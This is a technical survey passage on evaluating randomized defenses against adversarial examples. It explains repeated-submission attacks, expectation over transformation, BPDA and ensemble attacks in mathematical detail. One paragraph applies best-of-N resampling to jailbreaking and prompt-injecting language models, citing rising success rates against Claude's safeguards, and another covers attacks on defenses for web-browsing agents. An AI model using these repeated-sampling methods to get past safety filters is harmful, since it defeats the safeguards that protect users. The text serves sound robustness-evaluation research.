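If a randomized classifier labels one attacked image correctly on 70% of draws and a second on 40%, its expected accuracy on a single draw is 55%. If one error in ten independent draws counts as a break, the first image survives with probability $0.7^{10} = 0.028$ and the second with probability $0.4^{10} = 0.0001$, so expected accuracy is about 1%. A majority vote over many draws gets the first image right and the second wrong, for 50% accuracy. If the attack succeeds only when all ten draws are wrong, it succeeds with probability $0.3^{10} = 0.000006$ on the first image and $0.6^{10} = 0.006$ on the second, so expected accuracy is 99.7%.

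An attacker could report these results as a 99% success rate and a defender could report them as 99% accuracy, and both would have computed their figure correctly. Nor does knowing one of the figures allow a reader to work out the others. Here are three pairs of images with identical single-draw accuracy:

| Values of $p$ | Single draw | Any of 10 | Majority vote | 10-of-10 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
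| 0.3 and 0.6 | 55% | 1.4% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 55% | 0.3% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 0 and 0.9 | 55% | 50% | 50% | 83% |

In the second row, voting would fully restore the defense, but an attacker with ten tries would almost always succeed. In the third row, neither voting nor extra tries would change much, because the defense is nearly deterministic on both images.

### What ten errors in ten draws establish

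The 10-of-10 rule sounds like a demand for certainty, but ten draws are few. An image that fails in a share $p$ of all draws passes the test with probability $p^{10}$. To find the smallest $p$ that is still compatible with ten errors at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$p^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74.$$

Ten errors out of ten therefore support only the claim that $p$ is above about 0.74, so the defense might still get such an image right in one draw out of four. Showing that $p$ is above 0.95 takes 59 errors out of 59 draws, and showing that it is above 0.99 takes 299 out of 299.

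The evidence is much stronger for a whole test set. If 1,000 images each fail ten times out of ten, the classifier has made 10,000 errors in a row, and the average $p$ over the set must be above 0.999. A success rate below 100% also limits how high single-draw accuracy can be. Since $p$ is never smaller than $p^{10}$, an accuracy below 10% under the 10-of-10 rule, as for stochastic activation pruning, implies that single-draw accuracy is below 10%. These conclusions hold only if the ten draws were not used to find the images, because an attacker who keeps the images that failed on those draws may have kept some that failed by chance.

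Low accuracy under this rule therefore means that the attack works by nearly any standard, but high accuracy is little evidence that the defense works, as the 99.7% in the example shows.

### Submitting the same image again

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who keeps submitting the same image. They called the resulting weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs to see the label returned each time, but needs no gradients or knowledge of the model.

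With a deterministic classifier this achieves nothing, because the answer never changes. A randomized one gives a new answer each time, and the chance that all $N$ answers are right is the chance of one right answer to the power $N$, or $(1-p)^N$. Lucas and colleagues compared this with a deterministic version of the same defense, made by fixing the random seed so that every input meets the same random numbers. Somebody has to pick the seed, and if the choice is random, the fixed version classifies an image correctly with probability $1-p$. Averaged over images and seeds,

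$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[1-p\big] = \text{accuracy of the fixed-seed version}.$$

For the two images with $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.6$, the fixed version's expected accuracy stays at 55% however many times the attacker tries, while the randomized version's falls to 1.4% after ten tries.

The inequality that Lucas and colleagues state for each example holds only on average. For a single image, the fixed-seed version is either always right or always wrong. If an image has $p = 0.1$, one seed in ten misclassifies it, and a defender who has fixed such a seed gets it wrong every time. The randomized version would have classified it correctly in all of ten submissions with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so fixing the seed made the defense worse on this image. The comparison also assumes that nobody designed the image for the fixed seed.

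Lucas and colleagues tested the effect on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test photograph, grouped the answers into votes of different sizes, and computed how often each photograph would be classified correctly on every try if submitted repeatedly. As the number of tries grew, the randomized version's accuracy declined while the fixed-seed version's stayed level. This was true for every vote size they tried, including the 100 copies used in the original work on smoothing.

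Unattacked images also fail more often when they are submitted repeatedly. When Wang and colleagues ran one of their diffusion defenses on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, it was right in 91% of draws, but it classified only 77% of the photographs correctly all ten times. Some of the failures counted in an any-of-n figure would therefore happen without an attack. To see how much the attack contributed, an evaluator has to apply the same rule with the same $n$ to the unaltered images.

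Computing any-of-n accuracy from the average $p$ also gives the wrong result. In the example, the average is 0.45, which gives $0.55^{10}$, or 0.3%, instead of the correct 1.4%. Images that are hard to attack survive more tries than the average suggests, so accuracy falls more slowly than it would if all images had the same $p$.

### Estimating survival from a limited number of draws

Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, evaluators have to estimate survival from draws. Suppose an attacker may submit an image $M$ times, and the evaluator has run $N$ fresh draws on it and counted $k$ errors. The obvious method is to estimate $p$ as $k/N$ and plug it into the formula:

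$$\Big(1-\frac{k}{N}\Big)^M.$$

This plug-in estimate is too high on average. In the extreme case of $N = 1$, it can only be 1 or 0. For an image with $p = 0.3$, it then averages 0.7, although the true chance of surviving ten submissions is 0.028.

Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate of $(1-p)^M$, meaning one that is right on average over repetitions, exists only if $N$ is at least $M$. This is because $(1-p)^M$ is a polynomial in $p$ whose highest power is $M$, while the average of any quantity computed from $N$ draws is a polynomial whose highest power is at most $N$. With fewer draws than submissions, the two polynomials can't be equal for every $p$.

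When there are enough draws, the best unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{\binom{N-k}{M}}{\binom{N}{M}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $M$ of the $N$ recorded draws, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick $M$ draws with no errors. The formula therefore gives the fraction of possible sets of $M$ recorded submissions that the image would have survived. It has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate.

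Take 20 draws with 2 errors, and an attacker with 10 submissions. A random choice of ten draws avoids both errors with probability

$$\frac{\binom{18}{10}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{10}{20}\cdot\frac{9}{19} \approx 0.24.$$

The plug-in formula gives $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The unbiased estimate, 0.24, is preferable even though 0.35 would be exactly right if $p$ were 0.1, because the evaluator doesn't know $p$. An image with $p = 0.1$ will show no errors in some sets of twenty draws and four in others, and the sets with few errors raise the plug-in estimate more than the sets with many errors lower it. Over many repetitions with $p = 0.1$, the plug-in estimate averages 0.43, while the unbiased estimate averages the true value, 0.35.

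Running at least $M$ draws doesn't by itself correct the plug-in formula, which in the example still errs upward with $2M$. Wang and colleagues tested the formula for five submissions with one to ten draws. With one draw it badly understated the risk, with two its estimates were unstable, and from about five on they settled near the reference value. If $N$ equals $M$, the unbiased estimate is 1 when the image survived every draw and 0 when it didn't. This estimate is crude for a single image, but its average over a test set is correct.

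Language models raise the same problem, since they also sample their answers and an attacker can ask again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a prompt with a 1% chance per attempt of making a model answer a harmful request has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Actual rates tend to rise more slowly because some attacks are harder than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks that hid instructions in a prompt got through the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N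 Sampling*, modelled the variation between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the theorem about unbiased estimates, because their prediction relies on an assumption about how the chances are distributed. They also found that one attack did better than another at one attempt but worse at fifteen. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, used a counterpart of the 10-of-10 rule, counting a prompt as successful only if all $k$ checks judged it harmful. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points between $k = 1$ and $k = 10$. The drop came entirely from randomness in the judge model, since it disappeared when they made the judge deterministic.

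### The dispute over which rule is right

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, call it "statistically invalid" to evaluate a randomized image defense with a single draw per attacked image, as most earlier work on diffusion purification had done. They are right that one draw reveals little about one image. But if the draws are fresh, one per image gives an unbiased estimate of single-draw accuracy over a whole test set, since errors in both directions average out. This estimate doesn't show whether an accuracy of 55% comes from images with $p$ near one half or from a mixture of images that are almost always classified correctly and images that almost never are. That difference determines how well the defense works under voting or repeated submission.

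Kassis and colleagues also reject the average over several draws per image, arguing that a few fragile images can dominate it. This objection is weak because, in a test set of 256 images, the size they used, an image that fails every time can lower the average by only 0.4 percentage points. The real drawback of an average is that it doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

Kassis and colleagues prefer majority voting. They point out that an attacker with unlimited tries will eventually defeat any defense that has some chance of error, and that limits on the number of tries are often unrealistic. A login system can lock an account after ten failures, but filters for spam, phishing or child abuse imagery may keep no record of earlier attempts. They conclude that the defender should combine several draws into each answer, since it can't control which random numbers come up. They also report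 any-of-n accuracy to show what happens without voting.

Advising defenders to use a majority vote is sensible, but voting changes the defense. Diffusion purification usually cleans an input once and then classifies it. A majority-vote result shows how an improved version would perform, so it can't support a claim about the version with one draw.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voting protects against occasional resubmission, but they object that a defense that votes over many draws behaves almost like a deterministic one, which may cancel any benefit of the randomness. Voting also multiplies the running time, and a single pass of diffusion purification is already slow. They would instead have defenders estimate how many submissions an attacker could make, then measure any-of-n accuracy with at least that many draws. That number is hard to choose, and it affects the result because any-of-n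 accuracy keeps falling as $n$ grows, until only images with $p$ exactly 0 are left. Any reported accuracy therefore needs to include $n$ and a reason for choosing it.

Hill and colleagues accept only the definition of the classifier based on its expected outputs. They consider tests with few draws "not sound", because chance alone can make an image look adversarial when the defense classifies it correctly on average. In their experiments, the labels of many images varied when they averaged about 10 draws but were consistently correct when they averaged about 150. So they used 15 draws to search for adversarial examples and counted a break only after confirming it with 150.

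That standard is fair if the defender averages 150 draws. If the defender runs a single draw, an image with $p = 0.3$ fools the classifier 30% of the time, regardless of the expected output. An evaluation of $F$ would then overstate the defense's reliability for its users.

Averaging doesn't always favour the defender, either. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, take the same position as *Stochastic Security* but report results for both 1 draw and 50. They saved the attacked images and classified them again, so that only the number of draws changed. For a variant of the 2020 defense, going from 1 draw to 50 raised accuracy on unaltered images from 75.9% to 84.5%. Under a weak attack with an approximate gradient, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 49.8%, but under a strong attack with the exact gradient, it fell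 from 8.4% to 6.1%. Extra draws make the more common outcome more certain, which helps the defense on images it usually gets right and the attacker on the rest.

Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers report two numbers with each robustness claim: how many draws the defender combines into each answer, and how many answers the attacker can request. Both numbers are one for single-draw accuracy. Any-of-n accuracy uses one draw per answer and allows $n$ answers. Majority voting and expected outputs combine many draws but allow only one answer. Without these numbers, a rule's name can be misleading. Kassis and colleagues describe a "1-evaluation" protocol by Liu and colleagues that runs 20 draws on the final image and counts any error as a successful attack, which makes it an any-of-20 rule.

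The number of draws per answer and the number of attacker requests can also both be greater than one. Suppose a defender takes a majority vote over eleven draws for each of the images with $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.6$. The vote is correct 92% of the time for the first image and 25% for the second, for an accuracy of 58%. An attacker who can request ten such votes reduces this to 22%, which is still much better than the 1.4% without voting. With 101 draws per vote, the first image would be practically safe against ten requests, but an image with $p = 0.48$ would still be misclassified in about a third of votes. Because of images this close to an even split, repeated submission can reduce the accuracy of randomized smoothing even when each answer combines 100 noisy copies.

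## Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard way to attack a randomized defense. The attacker averages gradients over several draws of the defense's randomness to find one change to the image that works against most of the draws the defense might use next.

### Why one random gradient misleads

PGD moves every pixel value in the direction of the gradient, but a randomized defense has a different gradient in each draw. In the defense of Xie and colleagues, one draw might enlarge a photograph to 305 pixels and place it at the top left of the black square, while the next enlarges it to 325 pixels and places it at the bottom right. The same pixel then appears in two places in the network's input, and brightening it may raise the loss in one draw and lower it in the other.

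Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 over all draws, and single draws vary around this average with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is normally distributed, a single draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time. PGD uses only the sign, so a step based on one draw moves this pixel value in the right direction only slightly more often than a random step would.

An attacker could remove the noise by using the same pattern of random numbers at every step. The gradient is then exact only for that pattern, and the resulting image may not work against many others. This is why the attack on a single fixed pattern had almost no effect on the random resizing defense.

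### The objective and its gradient

EOT instead maximizes the average loss over all the random numbers $r$ that the defense might use. With $s(x, r)$ for the class scores from one draw and $\delta$ for the attacker's change, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(s(x+\delta, r), y)\big].$$

To climb this average loss, PGD needs its gradient, which is equal to the average of the gradients from single draws:

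$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(s(x+\delta, r), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_\delta L(s(x+\delta, r), y)\big].$$

For random resizing and padding, the average loss is a sum of 12,528 losses, each multiplied by the probability of its pattern, so the gradient of the average is the same weighted sum of the individual gradients. When the random numbers are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and the gradient can be taken inside it under mild smoothness conditions. In both cases, the probabilities of the random numbers must not depend on the image.

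The attacker then estimates the average from $k$ independent draws:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\delta L(s(x+\delta, r_i), y).$$

This estimate is right on average for any $k$. Its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gradient from a single draw, so halving the noise takes four times as many draws. In the example with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, ten draws reduce the noise to 1.6 and give the right sign 74% of the time. A hundred draws reduce it to 0.5 and give the right sign 98% of the time. For a given $\sigma$, the number of possible patterns doesn't affect the noise, just as the size of a country hardly affects the precision of an opinion poll.

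PGD with EOT changes only how PGD computes its gradient. Each PGD step now looks like this:

1. Draw $k$ fresh sets of random numbers.
2. Run the defense on the current image once with each set, and compute the gradient of the loss each time.
3. Average the $k$ gradients.
4. Move and project the image as usual, using the sign of the average gradient.

With 100 steps and $k = 10$ draws per step, the attacker runs the defense 1,000 times and sees up to 1,000 different patterns. Each step uses fresh random numbers, so some of the noise also cancels across steps, and an attack with many small steps can often work with one draw per step.

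### Averaging losses and averaging outputs

The EOT objective averages the losses of the draws. An attacker can also average the outputs first and compute a single loss from the result:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(s_i, y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad L\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i,\; y\Big).$$

If one draw gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their cross-entropy losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The average probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69.

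The weight each random draw gets in the gradient depends on whether the attacker averages losses, probabilities or raw scores. Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 under one draw and 0.1 under another. The cross-entropy loss changes with the true class's score at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. Averaging the losses therefore gives the second draw nine times as much weight as the first, even though the attack already succeeds on it. If the attacker averages the probabilities first, the rate is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for both draws, so they count equally. Averaging the raw scores gives every draw the same weight regardless of its confidence.

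A defender who averages the outputs of many draws has in effect built the second expression into the classifier, so an attack that averages losses optimizes a slightly different objective. The attacker can still use either expression, because the attack's success depends only on the defense's predictions.

### Origin in physical objects

EOT began with a problem that involved no defender. Adversarial photographs often stopped working when someone printed them and photographed the print from another angle or in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for changes that would survive all this. They treated everything that happens between the object and the classifier as a random transformation $t$, and maximized

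$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big].$$

The first term rewards a chosen wrong label. The second penalizes the visible difference $d$ between the altered and original objects after the transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The size of the change has no fixed limit, such as 8 levels per pixel.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a test on 1,000 photographs, each altered to make a classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label. Each altered photograph was tested under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and the right label 0.9% of the time. It was right 70.0% of the time on the unaltered photographs under the same transformations.

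For three-dimensional objects, the attacker changes the colours on the surface, and $t$ renders the object in a random pose. For a fixed pose, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Each step averaged the loss over 40 poses. New poses were slow to compute, so the researchers reused up to 32 of the 40 from one step to the next.

Finally, Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle and a baseball in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and recognized it in two. It gave the baseball the chosen label, "espresso", in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the right one in 10. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object. If a defense is tested with a fixed limit on the size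 of the change, more varied randomness could therefore prevent even a perfect attack from succeeding within that limit.

### The 2018 attacks

The mathematics of EOT is the same whether the randomness comes from a moving camera or from a random number generator inside a defense. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used EOT against randomness in several of the nine defenses they examined.

Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the neurons in each layer at random and scales up the rest to compensate. Its developers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradients over ten random draws at each step. The defense divides by numbers very close to zero, which can make its gradients enormous, so they also had to fix this numerical problem. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and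 to 0% at the usual 0.031. The average of the gradients isn't exactly the gradient of the average loss here, because the chance of switching off a neuron depends on its output and therefore on the image, but the approximation was evidently good enough for the attack to work.

The result for random resizing and padding is more instructive, because Xie and colleagues had considered an attack on all the patterns and dismissed it. They wrote that it was "computationally impossible" to take 12,528 patterns into account, and that the attack "may not even converge". Instead they attacked 21 fixed patterns at once, made from five sizes and up to five positions, on 500 photographs. These are the accuracies of a standard network called Inception-v3:

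| Attack on 21 fixed patterns | Accuracy on those patterns | Accuracy on random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of 10 levels | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool, an iterative attack | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The two iterative attacks overfit to the 21 patterns, almost always fooling those but often failing on others. Part of the difference, however, arises because both attacks search for the smallest change that works, which leaves little margin when the pattern changes, while the single-step attack uses the whole allowance.

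Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step instead of keeping a fixed set. This lowered the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, at a limit of 8 levels instead of 10. They also chose a wrong label for each photograph in advance and got the model to output it every time. An attacker can fool the model under every pattern, which Xie and colleagues correctly identified as the goal, without computing every pattern.

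### Transformations without a usable gradient

EOT needs a gradient through the defense in every draw, but some transformations have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded result unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

BPDA, the technique that Athalye and colleagues used against Defense-GAN and thermometer encoding, gets around this. For a transformation $t$ followed by a classifier with loss $L$, the chain rule gives

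$$\nabla_x L(t(x)) = J_t(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u = t(x)},$$

where the matrix $J_t$ contains the effect of each input pixel on each output pixel. This matrix is the part that JPEG makes useless. But a compressed photograph looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can replace $J_t$ with the identity matrix, as in the attack on Defense-GAN:

$$\nabla_x L(t(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u = t(x)}.$$

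The attacker compresses the picture, computes the classifier's gradient for the compressed version, and applies it to the uncompressed one. If a transformation changes the picture more than compression does, the attacker can instead take the matrix of derivatives from a smooth approximation of the transformation. The attacker should use the approximation only in the backward pass, the part of the calculation that produces the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in place of the real transformation in the forward pass, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

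An attacker can combine BPDA and EOT when a transformation is both random and impossible to differentiate. Examples are image quilting and a defense that drops pixels at random and fills the gaps with smooth colour. The paper that proposed both defenses called the attacker's lack of access to the random numbers "particularly crucial" to a strong defense. An attacker using EOT doesn't need those numbers, only the ability to draw others from the same distribution.

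This combination is still a common test of new defenses. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a way to purify images, includes an attack with 20 BPDA steps and ten independent runs of the defense at each step. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers defenses for AI agents that look at web pages, and uses only two noise draws per step. Against a defense that adds random noise to the page, accuracy was 39.6% when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 12.1% when the attacker did. The 12.1% is based on the worst of three altered versions of each page, including the one from the uninformed attack, so some of the drop may come from the extra attempts.

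Replacing a transformation with the identity works only if the transformation changes little. Blurring and JPEG compression meet this condition. Diffusion purification visibly alters even unattacked pictures, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives this as the reason BPDA is much less effective against it. Training a neural network to imitate the purifier may not help either. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack using such an imitation failed, probably because the imitation didn't capture how much the purifier's output varies between draws. Computing the gradient through the entire defense worked, but took two days on two data-centre GPUs for 64 images.

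### Random transformations and a stronger attack

The most thorough study of bad approximations concerns BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a defense that Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. BaRT applies a random selection of image transformations in random order, such as crops, rotations, blurs, colour shifts and compression. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet. Some of the transformations have no gradient, so they trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and used BPDA.

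Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested whether those imitations were good enough. The original code wasn't available, so they built their own version of BaRT. They attacked it on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, at a limit of 16/255. All the attacks used PGD with EOT and differed only in how they computed the gradient through the transformations:

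| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy with nearly all BaRT transformations | Accuracy with only the differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly from trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, otherwise from imitations | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

The attack did worse with the trained imitations than when it treated the transformations as if they changed nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each imitation had six small layers, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, while cropping a picture 224 pixels wide can move its contents much further. The imitations had also learned from untransformed pictures, but during the attack most received pictures that other transformations had already changed. Since the attack multiplies the gradients of several transformations together,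 one bad imitation can also spoil the combined gradient.

They then took bad approximations out of the question by building a new defense from differentiable transformations only, with settings tuned for robustness. It classified 89.0% of unattacked photographs correctly. Ordinary EOT, with exact gradients, lowered this only to 70.8%, but their own attack lowered it to 6.3%. The new attack differs from ordinary EOT in three ways:

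- It averages the raw scores over the draws, then maximizes the lead of the best wrong class over the true class. This replaces the average of cross-entropy losses.
- It halves the part of the gradient that passes through the main layers of each block in the network, which favours the part that passes through the shortcuts around them. Earlier work had found that this helps adversarial examples transfer between models.
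- It adds momentum, which means that each step also follows the directions of earlier steps. The attack combines six momentum terms with different memory lengths, because the best length varied from one defense to another.

Sitawarin and colleagues explain the improvement by the noise in the gradient. For smooth and well-behaved problems, the error after $T$ noisy steps shrinks roughly like

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

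so when $\sigma$ is large, the second term dominates and progress is slow. Their measurements fit this account, since the losses that gave less noisy gradients also gave stronger attacks. Momentum fits it too, because it averages over the draws of earlier steps as well as the current ones. It contributed most of the improvement. Momentum without the new loss lowered accuracy to 23%, while the new loss and the adjusted gradient without momentum lowered it only to 51%. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off.

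The gap between ordinary EOT and the stronger attack was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.8% under EOT and 29.9% under the stronger attack. A poor result for EOT on one dataset therefore does not predict its performance on another. The random defense was also less robust on both datasets than the ordinary adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 37.1% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10.

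AutoAttack did worse than ordinary EOT, even when Sitawarin and colleagues combined it with ten draws per step. It left 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette, mainly because its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. That is enough against a deterministic model, but a randomized model may misclassify the same image only occasionally, so the attacker would do better to keep raising the expected loss.

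### Where averaging fails

Better optimization and more draws deal with noise, but EOT can fail even without noise. For example, a defense might pick model A or model B with equal probability. The input is a single number $x$ that starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The correct class leads by $0.8 - x$ in model A and by $0.8 + x$ in model B.

At $x = 0$, both models classify the input correctly. Increasing $x$ raises A's cross-entropy loss at a rate of 0.31 and lowers B's at the same rate, so the average gradient is zero. PGD therefore does not move, and the measured accuracy is 100%. But moving $x$ to 1 makes A wrong and moving it to −1 makes B wrong, and either move lowers single-draw accuracy to 50%.

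A random start solves this particular problem. At $x = 0.3$, model A is closer to an error than model B is, and A's loss rises faster than B's falls, so the attacker reaches 1 by following the average gradient.

Restarts don't always help, though. Suppose the input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ that starts at (0, 0), and the attacker may move it a straight-line distance of at most 1. The correct class leads by $0.8 - x_1$ in model A and by $0.8 - x_2$ in model B. The point (1, 0) fools A and the point (0, 1) fools B. Following the average gradient leads to (0.71, 0.71), where both models are still right with a lead of 0.09. Restarts don't change this result, because the average loss is highest there, at 0.65 compared with 0.58 at (1, 0). Two narrowly correct answers have a higher average loss here than one error and one confident correct answer.

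Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found this problem in a defense by Pinot and colleagues, which trains one network adversarially, trains a second on adversarial examples made for the first, and chooses between the two at random for each input. With only two models, an attacker can compute the expected loss exactly. Even so, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved for linear classifiers with two classes that PGD on the expected loss can miss an existing adversarial example. Each step is the same as a PGD step against a single classifier that is a weighted mixture of the real ones, and an input that fools the mixture may not fool any of its members.

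Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), attacks the models one at a time, starting with the one the defense uses most often. For each model, it estimates the smallest change to the input that would cause a wrong answer, then adds a step in that direction to the change it has built up so far. It keeps the new change only if the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble doesn't rise. The method therefore checks errors themselves rather than the average loss, which is only an indirect measure of them.

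On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, with a small network called ResNet-20, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 61.10% under PGD on the expected loss and 40.71% under ARC. The first network alone had 45.66% under PGD, so the random choice had removed about five points of robustness, although the PGD results suggested it had added 15. Ten random restarts didn't improve the original attack. For four other network designs, robust accuracy was also lower under ARC than under PGD, by 14 to 15 points.

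Simple arithmetic would have exposed the 61.10%. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the best setting for the defense used the first network about 90% of the time. An attacker who ignores the second network and attacks only the first brings the first to 45.66%. Even if the second network then makes no errors at all, the ensemble's accuracy is at most

$$0.9 \times 45.66\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 51\%.$$

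Any evaluation of a random choice between models can include this check, because attacking one member at a time is always an option.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested an ensemble of three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others. PGD on the expected loss reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. If no image could fool more than one network at a time, accuracy could not have fallen below 67%. Many images must therefore have fooled at least two networks at once, although examples made for one network rarely fooled another.

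### The gradient dilemma

Wang and colleagues argue that EOT has a similar weakness against diffusion purification. In their view, some draws share a vulnerability, so one change to the image can fool all of them, while the rest would each need a different change. Averaging over both kinds mixes useful gradients with misleading ones, a problem they call the gradient dilemma.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose examples form two separate clusters. Purification pulls an input toward one cluster or the other, depending on the noise drawn. For an input between the clusters, the gradient points horizontally in some draws and vertically in others. They suggest that something similar may happen with photographs, since dogs come in different breeds and it is easier to make a cat look like one breed than like all of them.

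Their theorem divides the draws into two groups, A and B, with probabilities $P(A)$ and $P(B)$. For each group, a function $L_A$ or $L_B$ measures how well a change $\delta$ works, and rises with the probability of misclassification. The functions have their peaks at $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, and they fall off at least as fast as a parabola with curvature $m_A$ or $m_B$. The theorem considers peaks that are far apart:

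$$\|\delta_A - \delta_B\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{8}{m}\max\{P(A)L_A(\delta_A),\, P(B)L_B(\delta_B)\}, \qquad m = \min\{P(A)m_A,\, P(B)m_B\}.$$

By the theorem, EOT is less effective under this condition than an attack on one of the groups alone. The proof relies on the fact that no change can be close to both peaks, since every change is at least half the distance between the peaks away from one of them. If that distance is large enough, a compromise loses more effectiveness than it gains by targeting both groups.

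The proof supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the wording suggests. It compares EOT's combined score on both groups with the targeted attack's score on its own group, and ignores the targeted attack's score on the other group. The scores are also transformed probabilities, so a lower total doesn't always mean fewer errors. The theorem describes one way averaging can fail, but only experiments can show how often this happens.

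DiffHammer, the attack that Wang and colleagues built on this idea, takes ten draws at each step. It estimates how likely each draw is to belong to the largest group of draws that a single change could fool, and weights the gradients accordingly. If all draws seem equally vulnerable, the weights are equal and the method reduces to EOT. DiffHammer sends the combined gradient back through one representative run of the purifier instead of all ten, which makes the attack about ten times faster but slightly weaker.

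For one purification defense on CIFAR-10, DiffHammer reduced single-draw accuracy to 42.5%, compared with 52.7% for PGD with EOT. It also came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps. When the classifier behind the purifier was adversarially trained, most attacks did about equally well, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such training reduces the dilemma.

### The argument for correct gradients

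Kassis and colleagues reply that the dilemma comes largely from faulty gradients. They reject the idea that some draws are vulnerable and others aren't, because the attacker's changes also affect what the diffusion model does at every denoising step. An attack that differentiates correctly through the whole process can therefore steer the model even on draws that look resistant at first.

Kassis and colleagues found errors in all the earlier implementations they examined. Rounding made some programs run the denoising steps at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. Others left out part of the gradient in defenses that use the original input to guide the denoising. DiffHammer's code had a mistake in a shortcut for computing the purifier's gradient. Attackers had also averaged over too few draws, because their programs ran the draws one after another.

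They then ran DiffHammer and a standard attack with the same corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using ten draws per image. Under majority voting, DiffHammer succeeded on three more images than the standard attack against one purification defense, a difference too small to be meaningful. It succeeded on 22 fewer against another purification defense, which uses guidance. This is good evidence that selecting draws isn't generally necessary and can be harmful.

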